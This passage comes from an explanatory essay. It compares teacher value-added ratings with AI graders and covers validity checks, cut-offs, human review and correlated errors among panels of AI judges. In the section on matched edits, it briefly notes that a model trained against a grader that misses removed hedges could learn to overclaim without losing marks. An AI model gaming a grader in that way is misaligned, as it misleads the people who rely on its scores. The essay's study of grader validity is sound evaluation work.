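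Teachers' scores for their effects on behaviour were only weakly related to their scores for effects on test results. Education Next's *Teachers’ impact on student behavior matters more for student success* reports that nearly 40 percent of the third of teachers with the worst effects on behaviour were above average on test scores, compared with 58 percent of the third with the best effects on behaviour. If the two scores were unrelated, both figures would be 50 percent. A correlation of only about 0.2 would produce the actual figures.

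Teachers' effects on behaviour also predicted later success better than their effects on test scores did. Education Next reported that teachers with strong effects on behaviour raised their students' graduation rate by 1.46 percentage points, compared with 0.12 points for teachers with strong effects on test scores.

In *The Multidimensional Impact of Teachers on Students*, Petek and Pope (2023) found the same weak correlation in records on more than a million Los Angeles students. They then simulated removing low-rated teachers. Most long-term outcomes improved over 50 percent more when the ratings used both kinds of measure than when they used test scores alone.

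A gain of that size is plausible. Suppose teachers have two unrelated qualities that matter equally to students, and a district can measure both without error. Choosing teachers on the sum of the two then helps students 41 percent more than choosing on one (a factor of √2). A gain above 50 percent would mean that the quality missing from the test scores matters slightly more than the one they capture.

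*The Effects of Teacher Quality* links North Carolina school records to arrest and court records. Teachers' effects on test scores were unrelated to whether their students were later arrested, but they were correlated with college attendance. Teachers who reduced suspensions and improved attendance also reduced later arrests. NCTQ describes another study in which teachers' effects on unexcused absences predicted high school completion better than their effects on test scores did.

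These results are good evidence that test-based scores leave out much of what teachers do. They are not good evidence that a district should switch measures, because teachers can raise course grades by marking generously, and a school can lower its suspension rate by suspending fewer students for the same conduct.

### College and earnings

The best evidence for the scores comes from the tax records that Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff also used to test for bias. They followed students into adulthood and found that those assigned to teachers with high value-added scores were more likely to attend college, earned more and were less likely to have a child as a teenager. They estimate that one year with a teacher in the top 5 percent, instead of an average one, raises a student's lifetime earnings by more than $50,000, or about $1,250 a year over a 40-year career.

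This finding counts against the idea that the scores mostly reflect drilling for one test, since the effects of drilling should not last into a student's twenties. It is also compatible with Jackson's results, because teachers who raise test scores can do their students lasting good even if the scores miss other teachers who do as much good in a different way.

Rothstein reproduced the long-term findings with North Carolina data but disputed their interpretation. The estimated effects changed with the choice of controls, and Rothstein judged that they could not support strong conclusions. Again, the way schools sort students could bias the estimates. Children from better-connected families may tend to get certain teachers, and may earn more later whatever those teachers do. Random assignment would settle the question, but the experiments that used it measured test results, not careers.

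Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff do not treat the scores as a complete measure either. They acknowledge that classroom observations, principals' evaluations or student ratings may predict teachers' long-term effects better than the scores do.

### What the professional bodies advised

The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) was meant as guidance on what the models could do, not to "promote or condemn specific uses", but it lists serious limits. At best, most models predict performance on the test, and they capture other outcomes only to the extent that those correlate with test scores. A teacher gets no explicit credit for encouraging creativity or helping colleagues teach better. The association also warned that a score typically measures correlation, not causation.

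The American Statistical Association reports that most studies attribute between 1 and 14 percent of the variation in students' scores to teachers. Differences between teachers are therefore small next to all the other differences between students, but the association points out that this does not mean teachers hardly matter. South Carolina's estimates for mathematics fit this range, since squaring the standard deviations of teachers' effects there gives 2 to 5 percent of the variation.

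Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff replied that the statement cited no research and left out the experiments on causation. The experiments and the studies of teachers who changed schools support them on this point, at least for average effects in the grades studied. The later work on behaviour supports the statisticians on whether a test captures good teaching. The reply also could not rule out the statement's caution that the supporting results, which came from districts where little depended on the scores, might not hold once pay and jobs depended on them.

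AERA (2015) went further and cautioned against using value-added models for high-stakes decisions about educators. It set eight requirements for using the scores. Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, a critic of the ratings who had contributed to an early draft of the statement, quotes them in the National Education Policy Center's *Just Released*. Four requirements concern the data. The tests must be reliable and valid for the purpose, and they must be comparable from year to year. Scores must not be calculated for grades or subjects that lack such tests, and they must draw on several years of data and enough students. The other four concern how the scores are used. Users must have separate evidence for every claim they base on the scores, report error margins, never rely on the scores alone, and keep monitoring the system for unintended effects. AERA said any material departure from these requirements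 should rule out using the scores.

According to AERA, most evaluations cannot meet these requirements. Mathematica's *AERA Sets a Low Bar for Teacher Evaluation* (2016) argues that most models in use easily meet them, but that classroom observations would fail. Both can be right about different requirements. A district can readily supply several years of data and an error margin, but evidence that a low score justifies dismissing someone is much harder to produce. AERA concluded that the scores can be appropriate for evaluation, alongside other indicators, if there is "sound validating evidence for the specific purposes proposed" (quoted in Education Week, 2015).

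The Brookings *Response to AERA statement on value-added measures*, by Michael Hansen and Dan Goldhaber, asks where the equivalent warnings are for the alternatives. A district that drops value-added scores still has to decide whom to keep, and a principal's opinion doesn't have to meet a list of eight requirements like AERA's. Klees criticised AERA from the other side, arguing in comments published by the National Education Policy Center that no regression can isolate a teacher's contribution, because analysts never have every relevant variable, correctly measured. That is true of any particular model, but it does not explain why the scores predicted results fairly well when schools assigned classes by lottery.

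The argument has lasted partly because researchers come from different fields. Koedel and colleagues, who are economists, wrote in 2015 that the research was converging on many points. But in a later survey that Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues describe, economists, education researchers and specialists in quantitative methods interpreted the same evidence on the scores differently.

### Why agreement with human raters is not enough

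The usual way to validate an AI grader is to compare its marks with human ratings, which is like comparing a teacher's value-added score with the principal's opinion. The comparison is informative only if the human ratings are sound and the humans and the AI are rating the same thing.

Chehbouni and colleagues show how easily the second condition fails on SummEval, the benchmark of machine-written summaries. The original human raters compared five summaries at a time and were told to judge fluency only by whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Of three later papers that had AI graders rate fluency on the same benchmark, one used this definition, one used its own and one gave none. The scales also differed, from a choice between two summaries to a score out of 100. Correlating such scores with the human ratings means comparing answers to two different questions.

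The human ratings may be flawed too. A review of twenty years of human evaluation, which Chehbouni and colleagues cite, found that researchers often defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all. AI graders mix up criteria, so that a summary's relevance affects its mark for fluency. When human raters are very unsure, the correlation between their ratings and an AI grader's can be misleadingly high.

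A grader that ignores the content of answers can still match careful labels more often than chance. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple programs to predict the preferred answer from surface features such as length, punctuation and short sequences of letters. They tested this on five public label sets that researchers use to validate graders. On the four that contain pairs of answers, the programs picked the preferred answer 55 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

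The highest figure, 67.4 percent, was for human votes on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chatbots. People may have voted partly on length and layout, or the better answers may have been longer, and the data cannot separate these explanations. RewardBench, another of the sets, was designed to stop length from giving answers away, but always choosing the shorter answer is right for 59.7 percent of its pairs. RM-Bench did best, at 54.7 percent, because it includes every answer in three styles and compares them in all combinations.

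Chen and colleagues propose that researchers report how much room a set of labels leaves for real judgement:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − agreement from surface features alone

Suppose people matched the labels 80 percent of the time, and a program using only surface features, with no understanding of the text, matched them 67 percent of the time. Careful readers would then score only 13 percentage points higher than the program, and 70 percent agreement from an AI grader would be very weak evidence that it did more than pick up surface features. The full version of this comparison also corrects for chance.

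### Edits that should change the verdict

Most tests of AI graders change something irrelevant, such as the order of two answers, and check that the verdict stays the same. A grader that passed everything would do perfectly on all of them. A valid grader must also change its verdict when the quality it is judging changes. Chen and colleagues measured both:

stability = share of verdicts that stay the same after a harmless edit

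responsiveness = share of verdicts that change after an edit that alters the quality being judged

Stability and responsiveness are informative only together. A grader that passes everything has a stability of 1 and a responsiveness of 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has the reverse.

The score was meant to measure whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. One AI model made one small edit to each sentence, and a model from a different family checked it. Three people then judged whether either version overclaimed, without knowing which was the original. The study counted only the edits whose intended effect was confirmed by a majority of the three: 246 that should change the verdict and 96 that should not. Human judgments were essential because the study would otherwise have tested one AI model's judgments against another's.

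Seven AI graders then gave each sentence a numerical grade. The researchers converted the grades into verdicts using a threshold that kept every grader's stability at 0.90 or more. Stability averaged 0.945 and responsiveness 0.319, so the graders missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. The table gives some results, with invented examples based on the sentence "The drug may lower blood pressure in most older patients who take it daily".

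| Edit | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | "most" becomes "all" | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | "who take it daily" disappears | 37.9% |
| Wider population | "older patients" becomes "patients" | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added | "lower" becomes "substantially lower" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | "may lower" becomes "lowers" | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered (harmless) | "In most older patients …" comes first | 8.4% |
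| Formatting changed (harmless) | a word becomes bold | 2.9% |

The graders detected edits that made a claim cover more cases more often than edits that made it more certain. Average responsiveness was 0.383 for the first kind of edit and 0.262 for the second, and all seven graders showed the same pattern. A model trained against such a grader could end up dropping "may" and "might" without losing marks.

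Most of the graders were small, cheap models. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.561 and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, only 0.093, so the average is weak evidence about the strongest current models. A looser threshold would also raise responsiveness and lower stability. The stability figure is probably too high, because the researchers dropped two kinds of edit that added length and were meant to be harmless, after their human judges could not agree on whether those edits left the claim unchanged.

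### A grader that counted reported errors as hallucinations

A grader can also follow its instructions well and still measure the wrong thing if the instructions do not match what the researcher wants to know. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) found this problem in his earlier work and withdrew its main claim.

In the experiment, three AI agents planned a trip together, but the booking agent had been given the wrong destination. An AI grader compared each agent's messages with six facts about the trip and flagged every statement that contradicted one. When the agents could read all of each other's messages, the share of flagged facts rose from 0.289 to 0.554. This looked like contamination, with one agent's false belief spreading to the rest of the team.

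But an agent that wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon while the task said Barcelona also got a flag, though it had caught the error. Rodrigues had three AI graders from different companies sort the saved messages again. For each fact, they recorded whether a message asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed it to someone else, gave the right value or did not mention it. The increase in flags splits into two parts:

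change in mentions = change in assertions + change in reports of others' errors

0.1996 = −0.0208 + 0.2204

The whole increase came from reports, and the small fall in assertions could be due to chance. Of 50 messages from teammates who had read the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to someone else, one gave the correct destination, and none asserted the wrong one.

A more capable grader would not have fixed this. When Rodrigues counted mentions the way the original grader had, the three new graders reproduced most of the original effect. More data would not have helped either, because the error affected the two conditions unequally. Agents that see more of each other's messages have more errors to report, so the better-informed team got the worse score.

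The new labels also come from AI graders, and people have not yet checked them. When a different model played the agents, 2 of 40 messages did assert the wrong destination, and some later trials showed a small real increase. All the messages came from one experimental set-up with 13 invented scenarios, and the agents had instructions to flag discrepancies. The case is good evidence that this kind of mistake can create a large false effect, but not of how common such mistakes are.

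### A validity check in steps

The testing profession has a method for finding such gaps. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by AERA and two other professional bodies, treat validity as a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. The measurement theorist Michael Kane (no relation to Thomas Kane from the value-added debate) recommends writing out this interpretation as an argument, claim by claim, and then testing the claims.

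Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues set out the five sources of evidence in the Standards: the content of the test, the process that produces a response, how the parts of the score relate to each other, how the score relates to other variables, and the consequences of using it. None of this evidence counts unless the measurement is also reliable and fair. Which evidence a user needs depends on the claims being made.

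For example, the developer of the tutoring chatbot in Ms Reyes's school wants to release a new version if an AI grader gives its explanations of fractions a higher average mark than the old version's.

The first step is to define what the score is meant to measure (the construct) and the decision it will inform. Here the construct is an explanation's correctness and its usefulness to a ten-year-old, and the decision is which version children will use. The second step is to list every claim that must be true for a higher mark to justify that decision. The third is to choose a test for each claim that could prove it wrong. The results below are invented.

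| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The test questions resemble what children ask | Compare them with real conversations | 80% ask for a definition, but only 30% of children's questions do |
| An error lowers the mark | Add one arithmetic error to each of 100 correct explanations, and only reformat another 100 | The mark falls for 45 of the errors and 4 of the reformatted texts |
| The marks for correctness and clarity are separate | Make correct explanations harder to read | Both marks fall |
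| Explanations with higher marks teach more | Give children high- or low-marked explanations at random, then one question each | 71% against 69% answer correctly |
| Choosing versions by their marks helps children | Follow their results after several releases | Not yet known |

The fourth step is to work out how each failure affects the decision. Suppose the old version makes an arithmetic error in 5 percent of its explanations and the new one in 15 percent. The grader deducts three marks for each error it catches and gives the new version an extra 0.2 marks for its smoother prose. If the grader catches every error, the new version loses an average of 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 more marks than the old one and ends up 0.1 behind. If the grader catches 45 percent, the new version loses only 0.135 more and ends up 0.065 ahead, so the developer would release it even though it makes three times as many errors.

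The children's results do not support using the marks either. With 200 children in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 percentage points, so a gap of two points could easily be chance. The study is also too small to show that the marks are useless.

The last step is to narrow the claim or repair the measure. To narrow the claim, the developer could use the marks only to compare how readable the versions are. To repair the measure, the developer could replace some of the definition questions, have a program check the arithmetic, and repeat the failed tests. A high correlation with teachers' marks would not have revealed these problems if the teachers had also graded mostly definitions and seen few errors.

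### Which testing standards carry over

The rule that users must validate each use of a test applies fully to AI graders. A grader that does well on summaries may be poor at judging lessons on fractions, just as a test that suits one subject may not suit another. The Standards make a test's developer and its user jointly responsible for validation. For AI graders, the user must do most of the work, because a company that sells a general-purpose model cannot foresee every rubric and decision.

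AERA bars value-added scores for grades and subjects without a sound test, and a similar limit should apply to AI graders. A school that has evidence for a grader only on English essays should not use it on history essays until it has tested it on those too. AERA also requires monitoring after a system's launch. AI graders need the same monitoring because the work people submit will change even if the grader does not.

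Some requirements for teacher ratings have to be adapted for AI graders. The equivalent of several years of data on a teacher is a range of questions, wordings and grading models. Adding a second AI grader isn't enough to meet the requirement that a score never be used alone, because the second may miss the same errors as the first. The other evidence should be of a different kind, such as a program that checks the arithmetic, an expert's review of a sample, or what happens when someone uses the answer.

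Evidence about the response process is harder to transfer to AI graders. Researchers can ask a human examiner for the reasons behind a mark, though examiners do not always know them. An AI grader's written explanation is even weaker evidence. Zhang and Yang's faulty Mistral grader wrote a specific explanation for every proposal while giving almost all of them the same score. Matched edits are a better test because they show what changes the mark, provided that someone who knows the subject has confirmed how each edit affects the quality of the work.

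## Setting cut-offs and adding human judgement

A value-added score or an AI grader's mark can take many values, but a decision usually has only two or three outcomes, such as renewing a contract or letting it lapse. Somebody therefore has to choose a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes. Because every score contains some error, people close to the cut-off can land on either side by chance. School districts and AI developers often try to reduce the resulting mistakes by adding a second measure or a human reviewer, which works only if the second assessment is not just a repeat of the first.

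### The line at −2 in Houston

Houston's lowest value-added band began two standard errors below expected growth, so a teacher at −2.01 fell into it and one at −1.99 did not. Rothstein, a critic of value-added models, made this comparison as the teachers' expert witness, and the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas quoted it.

The gap between the two teachers is only a fiftieth of a standard error. The rating changes abruptly at −2, but if the errors follow a normal curve, the chance of landing in the lowest band rises gradually as a teacher's ratio without noise falls, from 31 percent at −1.5 to 50 percent at −2 and 69 percent at −2.5. Even among truly average teachers, about 23 in every 1,000 would land in the lowest band each year.

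The jump mattered because Houston tied jobs to it. The school board classed teachers who scored −2.00 or lower as "ineffective" and aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of them. It judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal.

A district can make such a line less arbitrary by requiring a low rating two years in a row. If the errors in the two years are independent, the risk for the teacher at −1.5 falls from 31 to about 10 percent. But the district would also miss more of the teachers it wants to find, since the chance of identifying the one at −2.5 falls from 69 to 48 percent. Moving the line also reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other. The district can use statistics to estimate how many mistakes of each kind to expect, but somebody still has to decide whether wrongly dismissing a teacher is worse than wrongly keeping one.

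### Five checklist items and a pass mark of six

Zhu's AI grader wrongly accepted 10.4 percent of the checklist items that were missing from an answer and almost never rejected one that was there. Suppose a student needs six of ten items to pass, and the answer contains five. The grader then has five chances to accept something that is absent, and one mistake is enough. If the errors are independent:

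chance of a wrong pass = 1 − (1 − 0.104)⁵ = 0.42

An answer with four items needs two grading mistakes to pass, which happens about 12 percent of the time, and one with three items passes about 3 percent of the time. A grader can therefore get more than 95 percent of its individual verdicts right and still do little better than a coin toss on answers just below the cut-off.

The errors in Zhu's data were not independent, however. Three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors. If wrong acceptances followed the same pattern, the error rate on missing items would be about 24 percent for those three questions and 6 percent for the other ten. An answer with five items would then pass 75 percent of the time on the three questions and 27 percent of the time on the rest. The average pass rate would fall slightly, to 38 percent, but a student's chance of passing would depend heavily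 on which question the exam included.

Errors can also cluster within an answer. In the extreme case, the grader accepts either all the missing items or none. The answer with five items would then pass only 10.4 percent of the time, but it would get full marks each time. Clustering therefore reduces wrong passes just below the line but produces more large errors, which can let much weaker answers pass. Zhu's grader was between this extreme and full independence, with a variance of 0.72 in the number of errors per answer, compared with 0.47 for independent errors.

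Since this grader is lenient, a school might raise the pass mark to seven. If the grader's errors are independent, the answer with five items would pass only 9 percent of the time. But an answer with six items, which deserves to pass, would fail 64 percent of the time, because it too would need a mistake in its favour to reach seven. It would be better to correct the faulty checklist lines, or to have a person check every answer that the grader scores at exactly six.

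The number of wrong decisions also depends on how many people score near the cut-off. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, Zhu's grader made the wrong pass-or-fail decision on 3.9 percent when the pass mark was four and 10 percent when it was six. The average answer contained 5.5 items, so many more answers were close to the higher mark.

A cut-off that suits human marks may not suit an AI grader's marks. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers. The human reviewers' scores averaged 4.3, while Claude's averaged 6.1 and GPT's 7.3. A conference that accepted papers scoring 6 or more would reject the average paper if people scored it and accept it if either model did.

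### Several measures, and principals who avoid low ratings

No American state based a teacher's whole rating on value-added scores as a general rule. Most combined them with classroom observations, and one of AERA's conditions for using the scores was that they never be used alone. Combining measures can make a rating more reliable. If two measures of the same quality each have a reliability of 0.4 and their errors are independent, their average has a reliability of 0.57, the same gain as from using two years of data.

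The published weights do not show how much each measure influences the result, because that also depends on how much its scores vary. Suppose a district gives observations a weight of 70 percent and value-added scores 30 percent, both on a five-point scale. Principals give nearly everyone a 4, so the observation ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.3, while the value-added ratings have one of 1. If the two are unrelated, their contributions to the variance of the overall rating are:

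observations: (0.7 × 0.3)² = 0.044

value-added: (0.3 × 1)² = 0.090

The measure with 30 percent of the weight accounts for two-thirds of the differences between teachers.

Principals often gave nearly everyone a good rating. *The Widget Effect* (2009), a report by the advocacy group The New Teacher Project, found that districts using a two-level scale rated more than 99 percent of teachers satisfactory. In *The Teacher Excellence System* (2023), Houston's current superintendent, Miles, cited that report and called it "an open secret" that most teacher evaluations are perfunctory.

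The reforms after 2010 changed teachers' ratings less than supporters had hoped. In *Revisiting The Widget Effect* (2017), Matthew Kraft and Allison Gilmour collected ratings from 24 states with new evaluation systems. In most of these states, the lowest rating still went to less than 1 percent of teachers. The share rated below "proficient" ranged from 0.7 to 28.7 percent, which probably reflects differences in the states' rules and habits more than in the quality of their teachers.

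Kraft and Gilmour also surveyed evaluators in one urban district, who believed that more than three times as many of their teachers were below proficient as they rated below proficient. In interviews, principals said they lacked the time to document and support a weak teacher, did not want to discourage someone with potential, disliked delivering bad news, and feared that any replacement would be worse. Some of these are good reasons for keeping a teacher. But when a principal raises a rating because of them, the rating becomes a poor record of how well that person teaches, and the test scores have more influence than the published weights suggest.

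### The allegation that Houston matched its ratings

Houston's teachers alleged a different problem with the observation ratings, that the district had a policy of making supervisors align their ratings of instruction with the value-added scores. The district denied it. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found enough evidence on both sides to leave the facts in dispute, but rejected the teachers' equal-protection claim without resolving that dispute.

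If supervisors did match the ratings, the second measure added nothing. In the example above, averaging a value-added score with a copy of itself would leave the reliability at 0.4 instead of raising it to 0.57. The published weights would also be misleading. In 2014–15, student performance counted for 30 percent of a Houston teacher's appraisal and instruction for 50 percent, so if supervisors matched the ratings fully, test results could have determined up to 80 percent of the appraisal.

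Matching ratings to value-added scores would also destroy evidence about validity. Researchers treat agreement between observers' ratings and the scores as a sign that both measure good teaching, but copied ratings will agree with the scores even if the scores are worthless. A supervisor may still have a good reason to look again after seeing a surprising score. To get an independent rating first, the district can have supervisors record their ratings before they see the scores, then keep both the original and any revision.

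### Houston's rating system in 2025–26

Houston stopped using SAS's value-added system in 2016. The state took over the district in 2023 and appointed Miles. His first attempt at a new rating system ended in an injunction, in a dispute over whether he had gathered the feedback that state law requires. In the meantime, Houston used a modified state system, which Houston Landing's *Houston ISD releases new teacher rating system proposal* describes. The state-appointed board then voted eight to none to approve the present system, which covers about 11,000 teachers, Houston Landing reported.

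The guidebook from Houston ISD (2025) gives 45 percent of the weight to classroom observations, 35 percent to student outcomes, 15 percent to planning and professionalism, and 5 percent to a school-wide action plan on which everyone in a school gets the same score. Unlike the old formula, the points for student outcomes are in a published table. For teachers of reading, mathematics and science in grades 2 to 8, it works like this:

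| Rank among similar teachers | Growth to mid-year | Growth to year-end | Final level | Total if the same in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97th–99th percentile | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| 92nd–96th | 8 | 16 | 4 | 28 |
| 40th–91st | 6 | 13 | 3 | 22 |
| 3rd–39th | 4 | 11 | 2 | 17 |
| 0–2nd | 2 | 8 | 1 | 11 |

If Ms Reyes taught in Houston and ranked at the 39th percentile on all three measures, she would get 17 points. A colleague with a nearly identical rank, at the 40th percentile, would get 22, and a colleague far above them both, at the 91st, would also get 22. The table also makes student outcomes count for less than their weight suggests, because every teacher gets at least 11 of the 35 points and the district intends about 89 percent of teachers to fall in the two bands worth 17 and 22.

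The published table is an improvement on a secret formula. Under the old system, even an expert with far more access than a teacher could not reproduce a score. A teacher who knows her percentiles can now look up her points in a minute. But the percentiles depend on every teacher in her group, so she cannot check them without all their results, and an error in a colleague's data can still change her rating.

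The new measures are also easier to understand than a value-added score, partly because they adjust for less. For social studies teachers in grades 6 to 10, all 35 points depend on the share of students who score at least 70 percent on a district exam given at mid-year and at the end of the year. This measures achievement rather than growth, so a teacher whose students arrive well prepared has an advantage that a value-added model would try to remove.

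Houston adjusts for generous principals by ranking teachers. It converts observation scores to points using a target distribution, which sets in advance roughly what share of teachers should get each result. It then applies a second target distribution to the overall ratings. On the final seven-level scale, the targets are 3 percent "unsatisfactory", 37 percent "progressing" and 60 percent "proficient I" or higher. If every principal added two points to every observation, the final ratings would stay the same.

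The ranking does not correct for how strictly each principal scores. Observation scores from the whole district go into one list, so teachers with strict principals rank lower than they would with generous ones. To limit this, Houston ISD makes evaluators rate three videos of lessons. Their score for each video must be within two points of the official score on a 15-point scale, and their total for all three must be within 1.5 points. This is a reasonable test of strictness, although a principal may be stricter with strangers in a video than with colleagues.

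A fixed distribution places 40 percent of teachers below "proficient I" however good they all are. MinhDan Tran, a physics teacher who spoke against the plan, told the board that teachers competing with one another would stop sharing materials, according to Houston Landing.

The system was still in place in 2026, and more depended on it. *HISD's New Pay-for-Performance Model, Explained* says that Houston's 2025–26 ratings set returning teachers' pay for 2026–27, between $70,000 and $101,000. (It gives student outcomes a weight of 30 percent, but the four weights then add up to only 95 percent, so the guidebook's figure of 35 percent is probably right.) From 2027–28 the district will use a two-year average. The first pay decisions therefore rest on a single year, the least reliable version of the rating, although the district limits how far a rating can move between years and temporarily protects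 the pay of teachers whose ratings fall.

At a July 2025 hearing in one lawsuit over the pay plan, a judge refused the teachers' union a restraining order, Texas Scorecard reported. The dispute was over whether a new state law required raises based on experience, not whether the ratings were accurate.

### When people review an AI grader's verdicts

An employer or a school that uses an AI grader often promises that a person makes the final decision. For this to improve accuracy, the reviewer has to overturn wrong verdicts without overturning too many right ones:

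final accuracy = a × (1 − h) + (1 − a) × c

Suppose an AI grader is right 90 percent of the time, and a human reviewer corrects 40 percent of its errors but also overturns 5 percent of its correct verdicts. The final accuracy is 85.5 percent plus 4 percent, or 89.5 percent, slightly worse than with no review. For review to improve accuracy with a grader this good, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one.

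Experiments suggest that this is hard to achieve. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks, which include most grading. Combinations tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and the AI is more often the better of the two now that models are stronger.

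One cause is that reviewers stop examining cases closely. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications with help from AI. Those with the higher-quality AI put in less effort, followed its advice more readily and made less accurate assessments than those with a lower-quality one.

Reviewers can also adopt a grader's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among job candidates of different races with equivalent CVs. Without AI advice, or with advice that favoured no group, they chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 percent of the time. An employer who relied on these reviewers to remove discrimination would have got almost the same decisions as the AI's.

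Human reviewers can also misuse an AI's assessment without copying it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists an AI system's assessments of chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but on average it did not improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave its assessments too little weight, and they also treated them as independent evidence when they partly overlapped with what the radiologists had already seen in the images.

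None of these studies tested a person re-marking essays, so the size of the effects may differ there. The studies do show that employers and schools cannot assume a human reviewer will catch errors. Employers and schools can measure how often reviewers catch errors by slipping cases with known answers, including some with wrong AI verdicts, into their ordinary work.

### Re-marking essays in Texas

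In the 2023–24 school year, the Texas Education Agency began using an automated engine to score written answers in STAAR, the state's standardised tests. The engine was trained on about 3,000 answers that people had scored twice, the *Texas Tribune* reported in April 2024. People re-mark about a quarter of all the answers, including those on which the engine reports low confidence, those of a kind it does not recognise, such as answers containing slang or another language, and a random sample of the rest. The agency expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year.

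The low-confidence rule and the random sample serve different purposes. Suppose the engine marks 10,000 answers and gets 600 wrong, and people re-mark the 2,000 answers with the lowest confidence and 500 chosen at random from the other 8,000. If 400 of the errors are among the low-confidence answers, the markers can correct all of those. The remaining 200 errors are in answers that the engine marked with confidence, and the random sample will contain only about 12 of them.

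Random re-marking therefore corrects very little, but the state needs it to estimate how many of the confident marks are wrong. If it finds 12 errors in 500 answers, the rate is roughly 2.5 percent. The low-confidence rule depends on how reliable the engine's confidence is, and that confidence may be high for an unusual essay that merely looks like a familiar one.

An engine's confidence in a mark does not show how close the student is to a cut-off. Confidence may be low on whether an essay deserves one point or two when the student will pass either way, and fairly high on a mark that decides whether another student fails. If passing matters more than the exact mark, a school should re-mark any answer where a one-point change would alter the result, as well as the low-confidence ones. The second marker's check is more useful if they cannot see the first mark, for the same reason that a supervisor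 should rate a lesson before seeing the teacher's value-added score.

### Nine graders, about two votes

A panel of AI graders is cheaper than human review. The old argument for such a panel is that a majority becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows, provided that voters are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether AI judges make their mistakes independently. Nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each pair was the majority view of 100 people.

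The models tended to make mistakes on the same pairs. Between two graders, the average correlation of errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey research converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 9 graders and a correlation of r = 0.391, the number of effective votes is 9 ÷ 4.128, or 2.18. The first five graders provide 1.96, and adding any number of graders with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. Human annotators on these data repeated one another's errors less and provided 5.8 effective votes.

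The panel of nine graders reached 72.0 percent accuracy by majority vote, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. On two other sets of sentences, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More complex ways of combining the votes, even with access to the gold labels, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. When all nine graders gave the same verdict, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

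These results somewhat understate how well panels perform. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. The comparison with the best single model also favours that model, because a user without gold labels does not know in advance which model is best. But a test on ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers gave almost the same number of effective votes, 2.0.

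*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for products sold online, found a similar correlation but a better outcome. Its panel of 21 model and prompt combinations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet it outperformed each of its members. The two findings are compatible because voting helps most when the members are about equally good, while several weaker graders that share a mistake can outvote a much better one.

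*SynthAVE* also shows which graders are worth adding. Graders' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, a second grader adds about 0.3 of a vote if it comes from the same family and about 0.5 if it comes from another. A new prompt for a model already on the panel adds little.

The choice of panel members can also change the verdict. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, changing a panel from an even balance of four model families altered 18.5 percent of the outcomes. A developer who chooses the panel after seeing the results could influence who wins.

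Agreement among the judges on a panel is weak evidence that they are right. In the peer-review study, AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score was higher for the accepted one 82 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the average AI score. This comparison favors the human scores, because editors normally see the human reviews when they decide. The low correlation between AI and human scores is harder to dismiss, although it does not show which scores were better judgements of the papers.

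### When a second opinion adds information

The value of a second grader depends mostly on whether it makes different mistakes. Suppose two AI graders each give the wrong pass-or-fail verdict on 100 of 1,000 answers, and a person settles every disagreement correctly. The errors that remain are the answers that both graders got wrong:

| Correlation between the graders' errors | Answers sent to a person | Errors that remain |
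|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 10 |
| 0.39, as in Kohli's panel | 110 | 45 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |

If the two graders' errors are fully correlated, the graders never disagree and the second is a waste of money. At a correlation of 0.39, the arrangement still removes more than half the errors, which may be well worth the cost. But a developer who assumed the errors were independent would expect 10 to remain, rather than the actual 45.

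A principal's observation adds most to a value-added score when the principal has not seen the test results and is willing to give a low rating. It can also cover something the tests miss, such as how a teacher handles a disruptive class. In that case, some disagreement with the score is expected, and a district that forces the two to match loses the information the observation added.

Even a different kind of second opinion, such as a person's blind mark, can share some of an AI grader's errors, so somebody should check a random sample of the cases where the two agree. In the middle row of the table, the 45 remaining errors are among the 890 agreed verdicts, so a random sample of 200 of those verdicts would contain about ten errors.

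## What courts required of teacher ratings

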